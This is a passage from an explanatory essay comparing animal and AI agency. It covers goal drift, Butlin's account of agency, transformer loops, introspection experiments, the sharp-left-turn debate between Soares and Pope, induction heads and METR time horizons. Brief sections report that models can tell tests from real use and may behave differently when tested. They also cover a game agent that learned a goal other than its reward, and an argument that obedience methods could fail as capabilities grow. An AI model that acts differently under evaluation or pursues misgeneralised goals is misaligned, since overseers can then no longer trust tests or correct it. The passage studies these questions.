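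This resembles the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, but there are other explanations. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, and a long record of one kind of trade is such a pattern. When models that had only switched goals stated a changed goal, it was almost always a mixture of the two, so they may have misunderstood which goal took priority. Drift is not inevitable, since the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In a direct devaluation test, an agent would earn two kinds of points with two tools. The experimenters would then announce that one kind had become worthless and withhold all feedback. They could vary the amount of practice and check that the agent had understood the announcement.

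A model may also fail a test because it lacks skills rather than goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures the skills separately. It estimates how well a model would do on tasks such as measuring and stacking blocks if it used its skills fully, and compares that with how well it actually does. If random choices would score 20, full use of its skills would score 80, and the model scores 50, it has made half the possible improvement over random choice. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not use their abilities fully, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

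*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. It changes the layout of a grid without making it harder, gives the agent several goals, and tests whether information about the goal can be read from the network's activity before and after it reasons. The internal evidence is useful because behaviour alone can mislead. A system with one goal might act as if it had another when doing so served its actual goal.

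*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes measuring agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it works and how long it pursues a goal. Persistence needs careful interpretation, because a rat can also persist out of habit.

### Butlin on reinforcement learning and minimal agency

Whether any of these systems is an agent depends on where the threshold for agency lies. The philosopher Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the most basic difference between agents and other things. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something in the world. By this standard, a bird that has learned to eat red pellets is acting when it eats them.

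Butlin points out that AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, has internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and that training connected them to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything. In training, each picture came with the correct label, and the network's answer had no effect on which picture came next.

Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how an output helps bring about good results later. Q-learning meets this condition, since the left door in the maze gained value only because of the room behind it. R-Max meets it by looking ahead. A system that only chooses between slot machines does not usually qualify, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. A planner whose programmer supplied the whole model does not qualify either, because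 it has learned nothing.

On this view, a reinforcement-learning system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. It remains one after its weights are frozen, because its actions still have the right history. A network trained to copy it would lack that history, so it would not be an agent even if the two behaved identically.

The learning condition is the most disputable part of Butlin's account. He accepts that a perfect copy of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. Many people would say it was one from the start, since it could plan its day as well as the original. Dennett objected to Dretske that it is unclear why learning should matter when evolution or design can produce the same arrangement. Butlin replies in part that, without the learning condition, a thermostat or a flower that changes colour in summer would count as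 an agent. He also doubts that an account based on reasoning in the moment could distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning of that kind.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues for a higher threshold, requiring an agent to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Monte Carlo control, which passes Butlin's test, would fail this one because it only averages the total reward that followed each action and never represents where an action leads. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) allows for this difference by treating agency as having several forms. On this view, reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and those that search ahead with a model can act for reasons. This distinction matches the one between habit and goal-directed action in rats.

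In 2022 Butlin argued that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs did not affect its later inputs during training. Its outputs affect its inputs only in use, when users add each predicted word. He called the ability to predict consequences a crucial step towards agency, because a chatbot that could predict a user's possible replies and judge which was better could choose its words to get that reply.

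Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on tasks with many steps, such as repairing software. Each step changes the next input, and the reward may come only at the end, so this training seems to meet his condition. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université summarise his later worry that language agents choose outputs by sampling from statistical models of human language, which looks nothing like pursuing a goal. On his gradual view, such a model is an agent to the extent that reinforcement learning, rather than text prediction, explains what it does, but nobody has a good way to measure how much it explains.

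### Transformers among the five architectures

Barron and colleagues classify nervous systems by how information flows through them, so their scheme can be applied to things that are not animals. Boyd (2024), in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, applies it to lab-grown clusters of human brain cells. He argues that looking for parts that resemble an adult brain works badly for tissue that develops in its own way.

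Barron and colleagues liken the centralised brains of worms to simple layered networks and to networks like AlexNet. They do not discuss transformers, but a transformer belongs in the same class during a single pass, because activity runs only from the first layer to the last. Each layer has several parallel channels, but these are not loops, so they do not make the transformer laminated in the way a bird's brain is.

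When a model generates text, it adds each new word to the input of the next pass, and this loop greatly extends what it can do. To decide whether a string has an even number of b's, a machine only needs to remember whether the count so far is even or odd, yet the transformers that Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested in 2023 could not do it for strings longer than those in training. A model that writes "even" or "odd" after each letter can work out each answer from the previous one and the next letter. The same year, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that writing intermediate steps lets transformers solve problems that, on standard assumptions, they cannot solve in a single pass.

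The loop carries little information, though. Everything a frozen transformer computes at one step can be recomputed from the text so far, and if its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each new token adds at most about 17 bits. Loops in a fly's brain carry the activity of many neurons at once, and that activity persists without being converted into symbols. The transformer may be best described as a feed-forward network with an external recurrent loop.

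Text also gives language models something like reflection. A model can write a plan, notice that a different order would be quicker, and follow the revised plan, so its representation of the steps changes the steps it takes. Barron and colleagues hold that each cognitive architecture builds on the earlier ones, with reflection built on lamination and recurrence. Language models seem to have part of reflection without lamination or recurrence. Either designed systems need not follow this order, or reflection through text is weaker than human reflection.

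According to the press release about their theory, AI is a long way from joining the list of brain types. The release dates from July 2023, before most developers trained models to write out long reasoning, and contains nothing specific about transformers. In it, Barron stresses that a bee is fully functional as soon as its wings dry. Language models still need enormous amounts of training to become competent, so that contrast holds. But it concerns efficiency and readiness, and a system could fall far short of a bee on both and still have a new architecture.

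### What models can detect about themselves

AI systems, like animals, can have some parts of a self-model without others. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had no language but worked out the shape of its own body by moving and sensing how it tilted. After they shortened one leg, it revised its model of its body and found a new way to walk.

Language models have no body to map, but researchers can test whether they detect their own internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded patterns of activity in Claude, such as the one that distinguishes text in capital letters from ordinary text. He then added a pattern to Claude's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials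 without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not just make the model answer yes to any question.

Another of his experiments resembles the fly's comparison of expected and actual motion. He put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for that word to Claude's earlier activity, it more often said it had meant to write the word. Apparently Claude was checking its output against a record of its earlier states, not only judging whether the word fit. The effect is unreliable, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

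Tests of whether models recognise their own writing give conflicting results, much as mirror tests do. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 picked out its own text from a pair with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In 2025 Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues asked ten newer models to name the author of a text. Only four ever named themselves, and scores rarely beat chance. Choosing between two texts is easier than naming an author, and a model may choose the text that seems more natural to it without recognising it as its own.

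In 2025, Christopher Ackerman adapted the logic of animal experiments to test whether AI models can use their own confidence. A model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, much as Hampton's macaques could decline a memory test. Models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs of this ability, even after he controlled for how hard the questions looked. The ability was limited and varied with the task.

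Models can also detect something about their situation. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell test material from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test item as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. This matters for safety because a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it. But telling tests from conversations requires knowledge of what tests look like, and a spam filter does something similar without any self-model.

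### The problem of imitation

People often write about what they want, what they are unsure of and what they are thinking. A system trained to continue such text will produce the same expressions whether or not it has the abilities behind them. Unlike a rat, it may also have learned from its training text how animals behaved in Adams and Dickinson's experiments or the mirror test. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have called this the gaming problem.

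Butlin's copying network is an extreme case that shows why more behavioural tests of the same kind may not help. Developers also train models to describe themselves in approved ways, which makes the models' denials as hard to interpret as their claims.

One remedy is to test for facts that no human text could contain. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to prefer risky options in multiple-choice questions, without ever describing the preference. The model then described itself as bold and risk-seeking. It could not have copied this from what people write about GPT-4o. But the training may have made the model bold in general, in which case it could describe itself correctly without introspection.

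A second remedy is to compare the model with an observer. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers and another to predict the first model's answers from the same data. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, at least on simple tasks, so some of its knowledge of itself seemed to come from within. Lindsey's injections go further by changing the model's internal state and checking whether its report changes too, which is the closest equivalent of marking a fish's throat, where the fish cannot see the mark without a mirror.

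Imitation of human writing weakens a model's self-reports as evidence of agency more than it weakens its performance. A model that writes "I want to finish this" may only be repeating a common phrase. But if it tries to fix an unfamiliar program, finds that the first fix failed and tries another, it has adjusted its behaviour to a result, wherever it learned the method. The problem hardly applies to DQN or AdA, which did not learn from human writing.

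### A profile unlike any animal's

A language model seems to begin at the top of Dennett's tower. It uses words and ideas that people have already tested, but once its weights are frozen it lacks the lasting trial-and-error learning of the Skinnerian floor. Honeybees have such learning, and their dance gives them a limited form of borrowed knowledge. Animals started with sensing and moving, and only one living species went on to develop full language.

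Language models gained abilities in a different order from animals. They had fluent language before they could reliably pursue a goal over many steps, and most control no body. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which adds robot movement to a model already trained on text and images. That model could already explain how flies allow for their own turns, which a fly has to do from its first flight.

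AI systems have different profiles, as animals do, and those trained only by reinforcement learning do not fit this description. DQN, for example, controls an on-screen paddle and has no language, so it is in some ways closer to an animal, though it cannot transfer skill from one game to another.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) tries to combine language with bodily need. Its artificial agent has a simulated body that can die, and it learns how its messages to a partner affect the partner's response and, in turn, its own survival. The agent learned to use language socially even when the experimenters reset its body after each round, but the bodily effects of one encounter carried over into the next only when death was permanent. Because the body is simulated, its needs are far from an animal's need for food. Still, the agent's words have lasting consequences for it, whereas a chatbot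 faces none when its conversation ends.

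## What evolution suggests about how agency arises in training

Natural selection has no goals, but it produced animals that do. It favored variants that left more offspring, and some of those variants could learn and pursue goals within a single life. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Some of the resulting networks can learn and pursue goals while their weights stay fixed. In both cases, the process produced something that can itself learn, so people look to animals for clues about AI.

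An outer process can produce an inner learner that uses different methods. Natural selection does not plan, but it produced rats that can look ahead in a maze. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues described a network that was trained with a model-free rule but behaved as if it had a model. Their result shows that the inner and outer learners differ in kind, but not that the inner one appeared suddenly, because they mainly compared kinds of learner rather than successive stages of training.

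### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Like natural selection, gradient descent favors changes that help immediately. It makes small changes that reduce the current error, so it doesn't favor a part that will be useful only after another part has formed. Barron and colleagues ask why a new brain structure would spread before its later benefits existed, and the same question applies to parts of a network.

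In other respects training differs from evolution, and in some of them it is closer to what an animal learns in a lifetime.

| | Natural selection | Learning in a lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | genes in a population | connections in one brain | weights in one network |
| What guides the change | how many offspring each variant leaves | errors and rewards that the animal experiences | the calculated effect of each weight on the error |
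| What the next generation gets | genes | whatever others show or teach it | an exact copy of the weights, or a new model trained on more data |
| Basic architecture | evolves | grows from the genes | engineers choose it before training |
| Source of experience | the environment | partly the animal's own actions | human writing, and the attempts of AI systems |

The human genome holds about 6 billion bits (two for each of its 3 billion base pairs), while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit per connection would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes can therefore pass on only a plan for a brain that learns, whereas training sets every weight in an AI model directly.

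For reasons like this, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes prefers a different analogy in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime's learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained model. Evolution then corresponds at most to the engineers' search for good settings. This fits the numbers better, but a newborn animal already has useful instincts, while a network starts from random weights, so training has to do some of the work of both evolution and lifetime learning.

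A network usually cannot grow new loops during training, whereas some lineage of worms must once have grown them over many generations. Engineers make such changes between models, and they can choose a design for benefits that will come later. In the experiment by Voudouris and colleagues, loops helped consistently only in networks that also had gates. An engineer can add both at once, but a lineage had to acquire them through steps that were each useful.

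Training text also comes from people, who already had goals and plans. A network can learn goal-directed patterns from it without facing the pressures that produced them in animals, such as hunger or competition for fruit. The order in which abilities evolved is therefore a poor guide to the order in which AI systems will acquire them. Reinforcement learning is closer to animal life because the system's actions affect what it experiences next.

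### Soares's "sharp left turn"

Some people who worry about AI use human evolution as a warning. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives an argument with four main steps:

1. Selection never trained human ancestors to build rockets, but the abilities it did favour also worked in physics and engineering.
2. Once those abilities were general enough, humans sharply outperformed other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo they can carry.
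3. An AI may reach the same point, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately.
4. Nothing similar pulls an AI's goals towards what its developers want, so the methods that kept it obedient would fail just as its abilities spread.

Soares calls this change the sharp left turn. It does not require an AI to rewrite itself, since humans became far more capable than chimpanzees without doing so. He admits that his view is hard to test in advance. For example, he is not reassured that language models answer moral questions well, since a system can know what people approve of without wanting it.

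Soares's evidence for the fourth step is that evolution "optimised" apes for leaving descendants, yet people invented condoms. The animal record supports his general point more strongly than he suggests, but it does not support his timing. Selection favours leaving offspring, but it produced creatures that seek sugar, warmth and mates. This gap is at least as old as bacteria, since *E. coli* will swim towards sugar-like molecules it cannot digest. It therefore did not begin when one species became clever, though cleverness let people widen it by making ice cream and contraceptives.

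The same gap appears in AI. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin had learned a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. Evidence from both animals and networks therefore supports the claim that rewarding a result does not make a system want that result. Whether this becomes dangerous all at once depends on whether abilities spread abruptly.

### Pope's reply and the role of culture

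The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that evolution provides no evidence about how abruptly AI will improve. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes humans' abrupt improvement to culture, which reduced an unusual kind of waste. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes pass on. Human culture allowed some of that learning to survive.

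He estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a 20-year generation that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while selection makes one. Even if only 1 in 10,000 units of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, which is a guess. But if a brain update counted for only a hundredth as much, culture would still advance about 1,000 times faster.

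Pope argues that developers use most of their computing power on one large training run, instead of wasting it on millions of small learners that they then delete. One method that trained with an inner and an outer loop used 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner loop, and a later study got about the same performance with almost none. Pope concludes that the human jump happened for a reason that does not apply to AI.

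He still thinks AI could progress very quickly if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. These would be different mechanisms, and people could study them in current systems. If he is right, the share of AI research that AI systems can do is better evidence about the speed of future progress than the fossil record is.

Jan Kulveit, in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, objects that Pope has the biology wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes, including imitation, chemical signals before birth and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. If passing on learning was so valuable and evolution had already found many ways to do it, it is odd that a huge advantage remained unused until one species found it. Kulveit suggests instead that culture began to evolve by itself, as ideas competed and spread, and that this second evolutionary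 process led to fire, symbols and trade.

He also imagines an ancestor that could easily learn from its parents but lacked one short, powerful message to pass on. Progress could be very sudden once someone discovered that message. His example is deliberately artificial, and he claims only that nobody knows enough to rule it out.

Evidence from animals supports Kulveit's doubts about the missing channel. Honeybees tell one another where food is, and tortoises and stingrays can learn by watching, but none of them has built up knowledge over generations. One commenter on Kulveit's post replied that such channels carry little general knowledge without symbolic language. That may be true, but then language is the main innovation, and it is the kind of change that could make many others possible at once.

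Byrnes makes a more useful distinction between three things that progress needs: new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to build on them without limit. He thinks Pope explains how people pass ideas on but neglects selection and accumulation. When he wrote, Byrnes thought publicly available AI models did not have all three, because they could not use what they worked out in a conversation to correct their permanent knowledge.

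This exposes a weakness in Pope's argument. When a conversation ends, a model with frozen weights loses what it learned, much as an animal does at death. Developers can reduce the loss by letting models keep notes or by training the next model on records of earlier work. The effect of eliminating the loss completely depends on how much of that learning is worth keeping, which no one seems to have measured. Byrnes expects a gradual transition that takes longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years.

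### How abrupt was the human change?

Soares and Pope both assume that human abilities took off suddenly, but they disagree about why. Stone tools are the longest record of those abilities. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make tools of different ages. They compared these with tools made by chimpanzees, by untrained volunteers and by random flaking, which take up to six steps.

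ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that tools from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago took one to six steps to make, so they needed no accumulated knowledge. Tools from then until about 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and later ones took five to 18. The maximum rose by one step in the first 2.7 million years and by 11 in the next 600,000. Larger samples tend to contain more extreme examples, so if more tools survive from recent periods, the maximum could exaggerate the change. The later rise was also sudden only on a geological timescale, since 600,000 years is about 24,000 human generations.

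*Expanding the causal menu* describes archaeologists' old view that modern behaviour appeared much more quickly, in an "explosion" in Europe about 50,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein placed the change in Africa at about the same time and attributed it to genetic mutations affecting the brain. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* explains that Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued for a slow accumulation that began 200,000 to 150,000 years ago.

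Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found no threshold at which a complete set of modern behaviours appeared. Innovations arose in different places at different times, and many did not last. There were also long periods without change, so they reject a strictly gradual account too. They think people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that population size and contact between populations largely determined how people used those abilities.

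Soares's own measures changed far later. Humans first flew in balloons in the eighteenth century, after their brains had been much the same for tens of thousands of years. That supports Pope's claim that culture produced the steep part of the curve. But culture may not have worked alone, because tools, language and brains may have driven one another's evolution. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes evidence that making more advanced stone tools uses brain regions linked to language, and that learning to make them changes connections in the brains of modern volunteers.

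Barron and colleagues hold that an evolutionary transition may not change behaviour at first. Nobody who watched people making hand axes could have predicted aircraft. Such a long delay is a warning for anyone who tests AI systems, because a test today likewise shows little about what a system could do with better tools, more copies of itself or a longer memory.

### An ability that appears abruptly

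Researchers can study training more directly than prehistory because developers save copies of a network as it learns. The best-studied abrupt change is in how language models use earlier text. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described pairs of components, called attention heads, that let a model continue a repeated pattern such as A B C A B. A head in one layer adds to each item a record of the item before it, so C is marked as following B. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, starts from the second B, finds an item marked as following B, and predicts C.

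*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes when this happened. At first, the models based their predictions on how common each token was and gained nothing from the earlier A B. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed and the models began to predict C. In the same period, their general ability to learn from context improved sharply, and there was a small bump in the training error.

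If each update used a million tokens, that period would include 2,500 updates, each changing the weights only slightly. As with the eye, a change that is fast compared with the whole history can still consist of small steps.

Removing the induction heads from a finished model shows only that it now depends on them. Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, which normally require two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the heads form very early in models of any size, as long as they have at least two layers and several heads per layer. This is good evidence that architecture determines which abilities are open to a lineage, since adding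 one layer allows a model to learn something that no amount of training had produced without it.

An abrupt change can still be predictable, and later work has helped explain the timing of this one. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified network and found that changes along only three of the many directions in which its weights could vary accounted for the new head. The time before the head appeared grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make the wait about four times longer.

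### An ability that fades

Networks can also lose in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight images with labels, then one without. A network could label the last image by copying the label of a matching image in the sequence, or by memorising every character's label in its weights. To test which method a network used, the researchers sometimes replaced the labels with 0 or 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless.

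The networks first learned to use the sequence, then gradually stopped, even as their error on the training task kept falling. The ability had seemed permanent in a previous study with the same settings because that study ended after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Adding layers made no consistent difference. A penalty on large weights seemed to keep the networks from losing the ability.

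Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer network to find out why in-context learning appears and then fades. The strategy that eventually replaced it was a hybrid, in which the network used its memory of each character to choose among the labels in the sequence. Both strategies used almost the same second layer. They differed mainly in the first layer, where the attention heads switched from the previous item to the current one. In-context learning could not appear quickly by itself, and depended on the slower strategy to help build the second layer they shared.

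This is an artificial case of the solution that Barron and colleagues propose for brains, and it shows that an ability gained this way may not last. When the image to be labelled was identical to one already in the sequence, in-context learning persisted. Both studies used small networks and artificial tasks, and neither shows that large language models lose the ability.

The 2023 experiments also suggest that learning on the spot arises when there are too many cases to store the answers. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer when there were more characters, so that each came up less often. It never appeared when a few characters dominated the data. Wang and colleagues likewise trained their network on many versions of a task, so no fixed response would have worked. Tomasello gives the same reason for the evolution of agency in squirrels. Of all the parallels between evolution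 and training, this one has the best support.

### Are jumps in ability real?

A different dispute concerns jumps in ability between smaller and larger models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

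The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a sum has to be exactly right, an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3 models improved smoothly at arithmetic as they got larger. They also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks just by scoring them more harshly.

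The same thing happens with tasks that have many steps. If a system must get every step right and has the same probability of success at each one, its probability of finishing is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 22% |
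| 0.99 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 looks like modest progress on the short task, but it turns a system that almost always fails the long task into one that usually succeeds. The jump is real for someone who needs the long task done, but nothing inside the system changed abruptly, so it would be a mistake to infer a new kind of mind from it. The same is true when a rat passes a lever test because its reliance on a model has risen slightly.

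The scoring method does not explain every sudden jump in test scores. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their general prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The sudden change that occurs when induction heads form also appears in the training error, which is a smooth measure. So sudden changes in training do occur, but a sudden rise in a test score is weak evidence that one has happened.

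### What task horizons measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

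In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR reported a fix that lowered those figures by up to 20% for recent models. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That month the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Because the best models have reached the limit of METR's test, its recent figures cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down in 2026.

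The growth is consistent with steady improvement. In the simple model in the table, a system that gets each step right with probability p has a 50% horizon of ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer, with no threshold at which the system becomes able to do long tasks.

Horizons measure competence rather than agency. The person who sets the task also sets the goal, and the test does not check whether the system would drop a goal that had lost its value. An overtrained rat that pressed a lever reliably for hours would do well on such a measure. But competence at long tasks may depend partly on agency. A system that makes a mistake on one step in ten and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes ends up with 99% of its steps correct. Since noticing and repairing mistakes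 is a way of adjusting to results, some of the growth in horizons could come from growing agency. To find out how much, researchers would have to record how often systems make errors and how often they recover.

### What a single history can show

Soares calls humans "the one real example" of intelligence being developed, and one example is some evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the share of such cases involving a sharp jump is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. They should give a jump in the next case a probability of one half, and raise it to two thirds after seeing one case with a jump. Pope is therefore wrong to give evolution no weight, unless we are certain that his explanation is correct. But two thirds is not far from one half, and even that increase assumes that human evolution was a sharp jump and that AI training is the same kind of process.

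We also can't tell from the single case of human intelligence how often such intelligence arises, because any species able to ask the question must already have it. Nor can we separate its causes, because larger brains, language, fire and culture all developed in the same lineage. Farming began independently in about six places after the last ice age, which suggests that some later changes were likely once conditions allowed them, but all the farmers belonged to one species with one kind of brain.

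Simpler abilities give better evidence because they evolved more often. If vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods each developed flexible learning separately, those three cases support the claim that learning tends to arise where fixed responses fail. But they are not evidence that the components of learning will appear together in AI, because a transformer lacks the brain structures that may link them in animals. A marker that works for fish may therefore fail for AI.

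Researchers can repeat training, unlike the evolution of animals in the Cambrian. They can start the same network from different random weights, save it at many points during training, and test each component of learning at every point. Singh and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments from two starting points and saw no important difference. With hundreds of runs and several architectures, researchers could find out whether the abilities that make up agency tend to appear together or separately in networks.
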